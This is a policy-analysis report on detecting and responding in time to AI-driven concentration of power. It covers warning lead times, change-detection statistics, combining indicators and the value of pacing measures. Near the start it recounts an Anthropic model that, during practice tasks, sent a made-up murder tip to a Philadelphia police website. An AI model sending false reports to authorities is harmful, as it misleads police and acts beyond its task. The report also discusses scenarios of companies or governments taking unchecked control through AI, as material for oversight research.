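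| Step | Example | Possible cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| The change happens | AI starts doing most of the company's research | None, since the count starts here |
| It leaves a trace | The company's internal models improve unusually fast | The company keeps the models private |
| Someone measures it | An auditor compares the models with those of rivals | The next audit is months away |
| Someone publishes the result | A regulator releases the auditor's findings | Lawyers argue over trade secrets |
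| People who can act believe it | Legislators accept that the lead is dangerous | Earlier alarms were false |
| They respond | A new law gives rivals access to computing power | The law has to pass, and the company sues |

Lead time is what remains, once people believe the warning, before a response stops working:

lead time = time until the change is irreversible − time until people believe the warning − time the response needs

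Suppose the company's advantage becomes permanent after 24 months and legislators believe the warning after 10. If a new law needs 18 months to take effect, the lead time is 24 − 10 − 18 = −4 months. The warning is too late for the law, even though the advantage won't be permanent for another 14 months. If a regulator could use existing powers within 6 months, the same warning would have a lead time of 8 months, so whether an indicator is early enough depends on how long the response takes.

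A small incident in 2026 shows how long the early steps can take. On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, told the police 9 days after that, on 7 October, and published a report on 9 October.

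The incident did little harm and had nothing to do with power concentration, but it shows that evidence can be on record without anyone noticing it. The tip was in the website's records from the first day, marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it only after Anthropic had contacted them. Anthropic had full access to its own test system and no apparent reason to overlook the problem. A company that wanted to hide something could presumably delay discovery much longer.

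Convincing decision-makers of a threat can take as long as discovering it. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for American intelligence for decades, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that a warning is incomplete until it has convinced someone who can act. In the winter of 1939–40, a German officer, Hans Oster, repeatedly gave the Dutch military attaché in Berlin the date of Hitler's planned attack in the west. Hitler kept postponing the attack, so each date passed without one, and the attaché's superiors came to distrust him. Oster's last warning, on the evening before the May 1940 invasion, was correct.

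### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify indicators by when they move relative to the business cycle. Leading indicators, such as building permits, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment, turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn afterwards. For AI power concentration, the reference point is when courts, rivals and voters can no longer check the group gaining power.

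| Indicator | Usual timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Leading | Developers need the buildings before they can run larger training jobs |
| AI share of AI research | Leading | Faster research comes before a large lead in capability |
| Leader's margin over the next developer | Leading or coincident | The margin may still be growing when rivals lose the chance to catch up |
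| Open defiance of court orders | Coincident or lagging | A group rarely risks it until it expects to get away with it |
| Labour's share of income | Lagging | Employers take years to reorganise work after AI becomes able to do it |

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to a sudden jump in capability. They want developers to monitor it in a standard way, because outsiders would otherwise have to infer it from much less reliable signs.

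An indicator's timing can differ between scenarios. Labour's share of income would probably be a lagging indicator if a company pulled ahead within a year, since few employers would have changed their staffing by then. If a government slowly became independent of its taxpayers, a falling labour share could be an early sign, because voters would still have some influence while it fell.

Measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models lag behind developers' real positions, since testers have to wait for models to be released. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, but cautioned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps by closed ones.

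A lagging indicator is good enough when people can undo a mistake. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust policies for workers in response to job losses they have already observed, whereas safety and security measures should be based on what AI systems can do. A government can still expand a retraining programme that starts a year late, but a court that can no longer enforce its judgments can't regain that power by issuing another judgment.

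### Why the earliest signs are weak

Early signs tend to be less diagnostic because rival scenarios look alike at first. A company that will dominate in five years and one that will merely do well may both be hiring quickly, buying chips and leading by a few months.

In this illustrative example, the leading developer's average lead over the next one stays at three months in the dispersed scenario. In the company scenario, the average lead starts at 3.5 months, and the excess over three months doubles every six months. Each measurement of the lead has a standard deviation of two months. The table shows the likelihood ratio for a measurement equal to the company scenario's average, and how that measurement would change the probabilities of someone who initially gave the company scenario a 20% chance and the dispersed scenario 80%.

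| Month | Average lead in the company scenario | Likelihood ratio (company to dispersed) | Probability of the company scenario after this reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 months | 1.03 | 21% |
| 6 | 4 months | 1.13 | 22% |
| 12 | 5 months | 1.6 | 29% |
| 18 | 7 months | 7.4 | 65% |
| 24 | 11 months | About 3,000 | 99.9% |

If the lead becomes irreversible at month 24 and a response takes a year, people have to start by month 12, when the reading is still only slightly more likely under the company scenario. Combining it with the two earlier readings raises the probability of that scenario only to about 33%. The evidence becomes overwhelming too late for a response to work, so anyone who waits for near certainty in this case will act too late. But acting at 33% would mean responding to many leads that would never have become dangerous.

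### How long a change takes to detect

When readings are noisy, a single one rarely proves that something has changed. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method in which the observer keeps a running total of the evidence that the average has shifted. Each reading adds its log likelihood ratio to the total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The observer raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold h.

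Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average shifts from 0 to δ. With natural logarithms, a reading x adds

δx − δ²/2

After the shift, x averages δ, so the total grows by δ²/2 per reading. This is the information per reading. Before the shift the total tends to fall, but a run of high readings can carry it upwards by luck. The chance that such a run, once begun, reaches h is at most e^(−h), so false alarms are on average at least e^h readings apart. An observer who can tolerate one false alarm in every T readings therefore sets h = ln(T), and

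detection delay ≈ ln(T) / (δ²/2)

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) proved that when false alarms must be very rare, no method can do appreciably better in the worst case.

With monthly readings and one false alarm in ten years, T is 120 and ln(T) is about 4.8. By this formula, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations takes about 27 months to detect, and a shift of 1.5 takes about 4 months. If the open-closed gap had a scatter of three months, as in the earlier example of warning levels, those shifts would widen the gap by 1.8 and 4.5 months.

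The formula overestimates the delay when false alarms are as frequent as one in ten years. A CUSUM designed for exactly the right shift would take closer to 13 months on average to detect the smaller shift, and between three and four months to detect the larger. But the calculation assumes that the readings are independent and that the observer knows the old average. Readings of the open-closed gap in neighbouring months depend on the same few models, so twelve monthly readings contain less information than twelve independent ones, and real delays could easily be longer.

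The delay depends on the square of the shift relative to the noise, so halving the noise cuts the delay to about a quarter. Accepting more false alarms helps much less, since tolerating one a year instead of one every ten years only roughly halves the delay.

### How long real warnings took

Epoch AI published one estimate of the open-closed gap in October 2025, and the data for its newer estimate ended on 28 May 2026, about seven months later. If readings came seven months apart and each was as noisy as the monthly ones above, the formula would give about 18 months for the larger shift instead of 4.

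Epoch's estimates are averages over many days, which makes them less noisy but adds further delay. Suppose the gap had jumped from 8 points to 16 on 1 May. The average from January to 28 May would have risen only to about 9.5 points, still inside the 90% interval of 7 to 11 that Epoch gave for the actual average. An observer who recalculated the gap every month from Epoch's public scores would have noticed the jump sooner.

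Some capability tests give almost no warning because models either fail them completely or pass them every time. AISI's tests of hacking skill are a recent example. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

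AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a harder range (its term for a simulated network). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no intentionally planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, 11 and 12 respectively. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

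AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release. That is quick for a government body, but outsiders still learned of the skill only after the model was on sale. The range also produced no partial results that could have warned them earlier. The Last Ones was more useful as a warning, because the number of completed steps rose before any model finished. The new result may overstate the danger to a well-run network, since AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the range, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

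AISI's estimates of the trend were also late. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection too. These doubling times imply 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth a year. The February estimate covered the period since late 2024, so much of the faster growth had happened before AISI recognised it.

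Legal deadlines can speed up only part of this chain. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 allows 15 days. Both periods begin when a developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. The false police tip probably would not have counted as a critical incident, but if the 72-hour limit had applied, the police would have learned of it after 75 days instead of 81. The 15-day limit would have made no difference, because Anthropic took nine days. Neither deadline would apply to a company's growing lead, because that isn't an incident.

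Regular audits could reveal a growing lead, but the annual audits that Illinois requires begin only in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). If a change is equally likely on any day, the next report comes on average half an interval later. That delay is about six weeks to three months for Anthropic's reports and six months for an annual audit, plus the time it takes to write them. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time, as financial traders do.

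### What makes a sign too late

An indicator can arrive too late because the leader's advantage has already begun to compound. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed in three months. A rival that gets the same speed-up three months later is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. Lending the rival more chips might have closed the original gap, but may be far too little to close the new one.

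An indicator can also arrive too late because it shows that a check needed for the response is already gone. If a president openly ignores a court's order to shut down an AI surveillance system, that is strong evidence for the state scenario, but the courts can no longer help. Hungary's electoral law was a similar case. It passed in December 2011, more than two years before the 2014 election, where it helped Fidesz keep its two-thirds majority. The opposition had time to adapt its campaign, but it was too late to block the law in parliament, because Fidesz had held that majority since 2010.

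Other warnings fail because no institution exists yet that could respond to them. The European Union had no general rule for withholding budget money from members that undermined the rule of law until January 2021, and it first used the rule, against Hungary, nearly two years later. An international agreement on inspecting data centres could easily take as long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. One likely reason is that a country has more to gain from such an agreement when it doesn't yet know whether it will win or lose than when it is already far ahead.

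Even existing institutions can be slow because their procedures include fixed waiting periods. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have been partly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Such waiting periods are easier to shorten before an emergency than during one.

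### Strong early signs

One reply is that some early signs are strong. Grabo's work supports this, because she valued evidence of unusual preparations, particularly supplies and transport, which an army has to arrange before it can fight. In the summer of 1968, weeks before it invaded Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union called up reservists and took trucks from farms during the harvest. These preparations were both early and diagnostic, because an exercise or an attempt at intimidation could explain tanks near the border but was a much less convincing reason to disrupt the harvest. Western intelligence saw much of this activity, but the invasion still surprised many Western leaders.

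Like a build-up of military supplies, data-centre construction is expensive, visible from space and starts well before the activity it supports, in this case training runs. But it is profitable whether or not power concentrates, so its cost reveals little about which will happen. It would be more diagnostic if an owner did something that made commercial sense only as a way to dominate, such as leaving a finished data centre idle when rivals had offered a high price to use it.

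Changes to legal checks are often better early signs, especially for the state scenario. Suppose a government passes a law that stops courts from inspecting its AI systems. For illustration, assume the chance of such a law within a year is 3% in the dispersed scenario, 6% in the company scenario and 24% in the state scenario. With priors of 70%, 20% and 10%, the law would raise the probability of the state scenario from 10% to about 42%. The law might also come years before the government used this freedom to do anything drastic.

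However, unlike a military attack, power can concentrate without anyone planning it. A company may gain a decisive lead by doing what its rivals are also trying to do, with no telltale preparations to find. Even a faction with a plan may not need a new law if existing emergency powers are broad enough. Legal changes are therefore good evidence when they occur, but their absence is only weakly reassuring.

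Grabo also warned that the timing of an attack is much harder to predict than its likelihood, because leaders postpone their plans. This uncertainty about timing makes a quiet period weaker evidence that nothing is planned. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that officials plan to seize control of a developer, and that officials with such a plan have a 10% chance of acting in any given month. After three months without an attempt, the probability of a plan falls only to about 42%. If the observer had been sure that officials with a plan would act within three months, the probability would have fallen to zero.

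### A takeover in nine months and one in ten years

The same indicator can be useless against a fast takeover and adequate against a slow one. Imagine that its average drifts steadily by three standard deviations in total, over either nine months or ten years. Each reading becomes more informative as the drift continues. If the average moves by r standard deviations a month, adding up the information gives

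detection delay ≈ (6 × ln(T) / r²)^(1/3)

With monthly readings and one false alarm in ten years, detection takes about 6 months for the fast takeover and 36 months for the slow one, but the 36 months are a much smaller share of the time available. The other figures in the table are illustrative, including the longer time assumed for people to believe evidence of slow change.

| | Takeover in nine months | Takeover in ten years |
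|---|---|---|
| Time until it is irreversible | 9 months | 120 months |
| Detection | 6 months | 36 months |
| Publication and belief | 2 months | 24 months |
| Lead time if existing powers are enough (1 month) | 0 | 59 months |
| Lead time if a new law is necessary (18 months) | −17 months | 42 months |

In the fast case, a response that depends on a new law fails even if detection and belief take no time. Only responses prepared beforehand can work, such as a regulator using an existing power to halt a training run. Better measurement is very useful in this case, because halving the noise would bring detection forward by more than two months, which might provide a usable warning where there would otherwise be none.

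Haste also makes decisions worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century running at ten times its real speed, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

The ten-year figure for the slow case assumes that the institutions that would respond keep working throughout. If a government gained control of the courts in year four, a response through the courts would have to take effect by month 48. People would not believe the warning until month 60, so the response would come more than a year too late.

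People can also get used to slow change. In the ten-year example, the indicator moves only 0.3 standard deviations a year, so an observer who compares each year with the one before would see mostly noise. Comparing every reading with a fixed baseline, such as the 2026 average, would make the drift visible, but the observer would have to decide whether conditions in 2026 were normal.

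## Combining indicators and deciding when to act

Someone who watches a dozen indicators will usually see several weak signs and no strong one. To decide whether to act, they have to combine the signs into one estimate and weigh it against the downsides of acting. When combining the signs, it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

### Evidence that counts only once

For two observations, E₁ and E₂, the combined likelihood ratio of concentration (C) to no concentration (D) is

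[P(E₁ | C) / P(E₁ | D)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, C) / P(E₂ | E₁, D)]

The second factor measures what E₂ adds once E₁ is known. If E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂ within each scenario, this factor equals the ordinary ratio for E₂, and the two separate ratios can be multiplied. Multiplying them is still valid if the signs tend to appear together only because concentration makes both more likely, but it can give the wrong result if the signs are also linked within a scenario.

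Suppose the probability that power is concentrating is 10%, and two research groups each report that the leading developer is pulling away. Each report is 60% likely if power is concentrating and 20% likely if it is not, so one report triples the odds of concentration. If the groups ran separate tests with unrelated errors, the two reports together multiply the odds by 9 and raise the probability to 50%. If both groups took their scores from the same benchmark data, the second report was bound to agree with the first and adds no evidence, so the probability rises only to 25%.

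Partial overlap also weakens the evidence. If the second group copies the first group's report half the time and tests independently otherwise, both reports appear with a probability of 0.48 if power is concentrating and 0.12 if it is not. The ratio is 4, much closer to the 3 for a single report than to the 9 for two independent ones.

Dependence between two signs can also make them stronger together than their separate ratios suggest. Suppose a developer pauses the release of new models with probability 0.65 in the company scenario and 0.5 in the dispersed one, and immediately uses its newest model for capabilities research with probability 0.6 in both. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.3. But a developer that pauses out of caution would probably also be slow to use the model itself. If the two signs occur together with probability 0.5 in the company scenario and 0.2 in the dispersed one, their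 combined ratio is 2.5.

### Grouping indicators by source and cause

Nobody has enough data to estimate these conditional probabilities, but a practical substitute is to group readings that share a source or cause and count only the strongest in each group. The table applies this to the eight observed readings with rough ratios earlier in this report, using the top of each range for the state scenario relative to the dispersed one.

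| Group | Readings | What they share | All multiplied | Strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and money | Five companies' share of compute, the American share of new compute, Chinese companies' revenue | Large investment in American data centres | 3.1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude's share of research, the pause in releases | One company's decisions and its own account of them | 2.8 | 2 |
| Government control | The forced withdrawal, the refusal to publish the testing framework | One administration's policy | 7.5 | 3 |
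| Customers | American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models | Nothing else in the group | 1 | 1 |
| Product | | | About 66 | 12 |

Multiplying related readings as if they were independent makes the evidence for the state scenario look more than five times as strong. Even 12 is an upper limit, because it uses the most alarming end of every range. Counting only the strongest reading in each group assumes that the others add nothing, which may be too severe. For instance, the refusal to publish the testing framework is separate evidence if the administration would have been just as secretive without the withdrawal. But the groups are not fully independent, since rapid AI progress could lead to more data centres, more automated research and more government intervention at once.

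Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. Ten forecasters who rely on the same model of AI progress may provide little more evidence than one. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals instead of trusting one, but this helps only if the signals have different flaws.

That is also a good test for a set of forecasting questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to develop clusters of questions that indicate early which imagined future is emerging. A cluster with questions about chip ownership, court rulings and customers' switching costs would be more useful for this than one with three questions about the same capability index.

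### A rule for acting

Let p be the probability that power is concentrating, L the loss if it does, and a the share of that loss that a response can still avoid. The response reduces the expected loss by p × L × a, so it is worth its cost c if

p × L × a > c

The probability therefore has to exceed c / (L × a). If the cost is 1 and the loss is 50, the threshold is 2% when the whole loss is avoidable and 10% when only a fifth of it is. The table also gives the likelihood ratio needed to raise a 1% probability to each threshold. The figures are illustrative.

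| Share of the loss still avoidable | Probability needed to act | Likelihood ratio needed from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2 |
| 50% | 4% | 4 |
| 20% | 10% | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 66 |

Late evidence therefore has to be stronger to justify the same response, and once a response can no longer prevent any harm, no probability is high enough to justify it. Late evidence often is stronger, because a growing lead becomes easier to tell from an ordinary one. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence improves faster than the threshold for acting rises.

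The cost of a response has to include any harm it does. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed regulation can favour rich incumbents over startups and hinder open-source development, which concentrates power among a few laboratories. Suppose a response against company dominance raised the probability of the state scenario by one percentage point, and that this scenario also had a loss of 50. That would add 0.5 to the response's cost and raise the thresholds from 2% and 10% to 3% and 15%.

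One objection is that a large enough loss justifies almost anything. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold would be 0.02%, and nobody can tell a 0.02% chance of power concentration from a 0.01% chance. Counting the response's own risk of catastrophe on the same scale weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar worry, that people can defend every further safety measure by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. They therefore favour measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as training government staff to evaluate AI systems.

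Cheap, reversible steps are the other way to act under this much uncertainty. Suppose the probability of concentration is 3% and everyone will know in a year whether it is happening. By then only 20% of the loss will be avoidable, or 60% if someone prepares now at a cost of 0.1, for example by drafting a law and training inspectors. With the same cost of 1 and loss of 50, the expected benefits after costs are:

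- responding fully now: 0.03 × 50 − 1 = 0.5
- waiting without preparing: 0.03 × (0.2 × 50 − 1) = 0.27
- preparing now and responding if necessary: 0.03 × (0.6 × 50 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.77

A full response now passes the test, but preparation is better because it avoids an unnecessary full response in the 97% of cases where power is not concentrating. This advantage would shrink if the evidence were still unclear in a year.

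### When another observation is worth paying for

Information is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Suppose an audit has a 60% chance of finding a problem if power is concentrating and a 20% chance if it is not. Suppose also that a fifth of the loss is still avoidable, so the threshold for acting is a 10% probability that power is concentrating.

| Probability before the audit | After a problem | After a clean result | Effect on the decision |
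|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 1% | None, since neither result justifies acting |
| 8% | 21% | 4% | A problem leads to a response |
| 30% | 56% | 18% | None, since both results justify acting |

At a probability of 8%, the audit is worth up to about a quarter of the cost of the response. At 2% or 30%, it is worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it is. A slow audit can lose its value. If only a tenth of the loss were still avoidable when the result arrived, the threshold for acting would be 20%, and the same audit at 8% would be worth less than 1% of the cost of the response.

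### Which questions would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which observations would most change people's estimates of AI risk. It studied the risk of human extinction, so its scores don't transfer to power concentration, but its method could.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate significantly. Each such event is a node in a conditional tree, with a factor by which it raises or lowers the probability of what comes next. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria.

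Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers scored each question by its "value of information", which is how much the answer would change a forecaster's belief on average. An event that would change beliefs a lot therefore still scores low if it is almost impossible. They also expressed each score as a share of the maximum possible score, which is roughly the share of the uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove.

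| Question | Origin | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights ("administrative disempowerment") | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting platform | 0.28% |
| Restrictions on compute | Forecasting platform | 0.13% |

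The platform questions were the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Careful selection clearly helped, but even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty.

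The question on administrative disempowerment is the closest to the state scenario. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. That would be strong evidence, but it would come after serious damage to one of the main checks on a government. FRI's score measures a change in belief and ignores whether anyone can still respond. An earlier question with a lower score could easily be more useful for deciding when to act.

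The scores are also tentative, because only eight people provided them, spending no more than a minute on each question, and people may not change their minds in the way they predict. FRI can begin to check this when the first questions are settled in 2030. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes a test that doesn't require waiting. It scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, including judgements of how informative a question is. But a bias shared by the whole group would look like skill.

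In 2023 FRI also brought together 22 experts and superforecasters, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The experts spent a median of 31 hours reading and debating, while the superforecasters spent 80. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Settling one group's questions would often not have persuaded the other. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability are much discussed but were not strong cruxes.

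People who disagree about power concentration may also disagree about which indicators matter. Someone who fears a company's runaway lead would learn most from comparing developers' research speed, while someone who fears a president would learn more from court cases. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes FRI's approach as asking everyone many conditional questions about the same outcome. It suggests that people also take someone else's whole breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities. This could show whether two people disagree about the facts or about which facts matter.

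### Fixed triggers or continuing assessment

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a stated way if an indicator crosses a stated level. Its advocates want people to agree on the level before anyone knows whose interests it will hurt. A fixed level also makes it harder to explain away each new sign. Pachocki's proposal for limits based on perplexity is one example of such a commitment.

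Advance work also saves time. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that unless companies and governments prepare beforehand to slow AI development, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly expects policymakers to turn to a flawed plan if nobody has worked out a better one.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, caution against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. The report gives three reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can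 fully foresee.

The history is weaker evidence against if-then commitments than it seems, because no government had promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam. It shows that milestones don't produce a response by themselves, which is partly why advocates want commitments. The three reasons are more persuasive. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. But people could dispute whether even this trigger had been met. Given Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, they could disagree about whether leading a project counts as automating it and whether one company's figure is enough.

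Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against waiting for a danger threshold before slowing down. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company's promise to stop later is also hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that the company is serious because it requires a sacrifice. If the case for a model's safety rests on loose judgement, regulators could also favour some companies over others, which matters for the state scenario.

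Westover would ideally have a competent team continually judge how much AI research is safe, but doubts that anyone could agree on this or write it into law. Westover therefore suggests, among other stopgaps, a fixed rule that applies immediately, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

The rule for acting suggests combining triggers with judgement according to the cost of the response. A cheap, reversible response can be automatic, because a false alarm does little harm. If an extra audit costs 0.05 and could avert the whole loss of 50, a 0.1% chance of concentration is enough to justify it. For an expensive response, an indicator crossing its trigger level could oblige a named body to decide within 30 days whether to act, and to publish its reasons if it does nothing. The body would also have to review the trigger level regularly, because the probability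 needed to justify acting rises as less of the loss can still be avoided.

### What a response buys

Even a prompt response may achieve little. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is a useful example because forecasters have modelled its effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

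The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, although Lifland and his colleagues there think this is a slight underestimate. The table compares it with other measures.

| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
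| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The last estimate, from Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, assumes that the cap starts in January 2027. A repeated wait has more effect than a single long delay because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

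These figures are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and an error in that model would affect their results as well as Lifland's. The group also favours a much stronger slowdown than Anthropic does. But the difference between three days and a year is so large that the ranking would probably hold despite considerable errors.

To value this difference using the rule for acting, suppose that the probability of concentration is 10%, the loss is 50, and the avoidable share falls steadily from 100% to 20% over two years. If postponing AI progress postpones that fall by the same amount, a year's delay preserves 40 percentage points of the avoidable share and is worth 0.1 × 50 × 0.4 = 2. A delay of two and a half days preserves about 0.3 points and is worth about 0.014. If either delay caused a loss of 1, only the year's delay would be worthwhile.

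This calculation counts only the time gained. Anthropic's delay could be worth more if the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, or if rivals follow its example. It could be worth less if Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its compute to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised this possibility. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. If such a disclosure showed that Anthropic's capabilities research was using as much compute as before, the delay would look more like a change of schedule than a slowdown.
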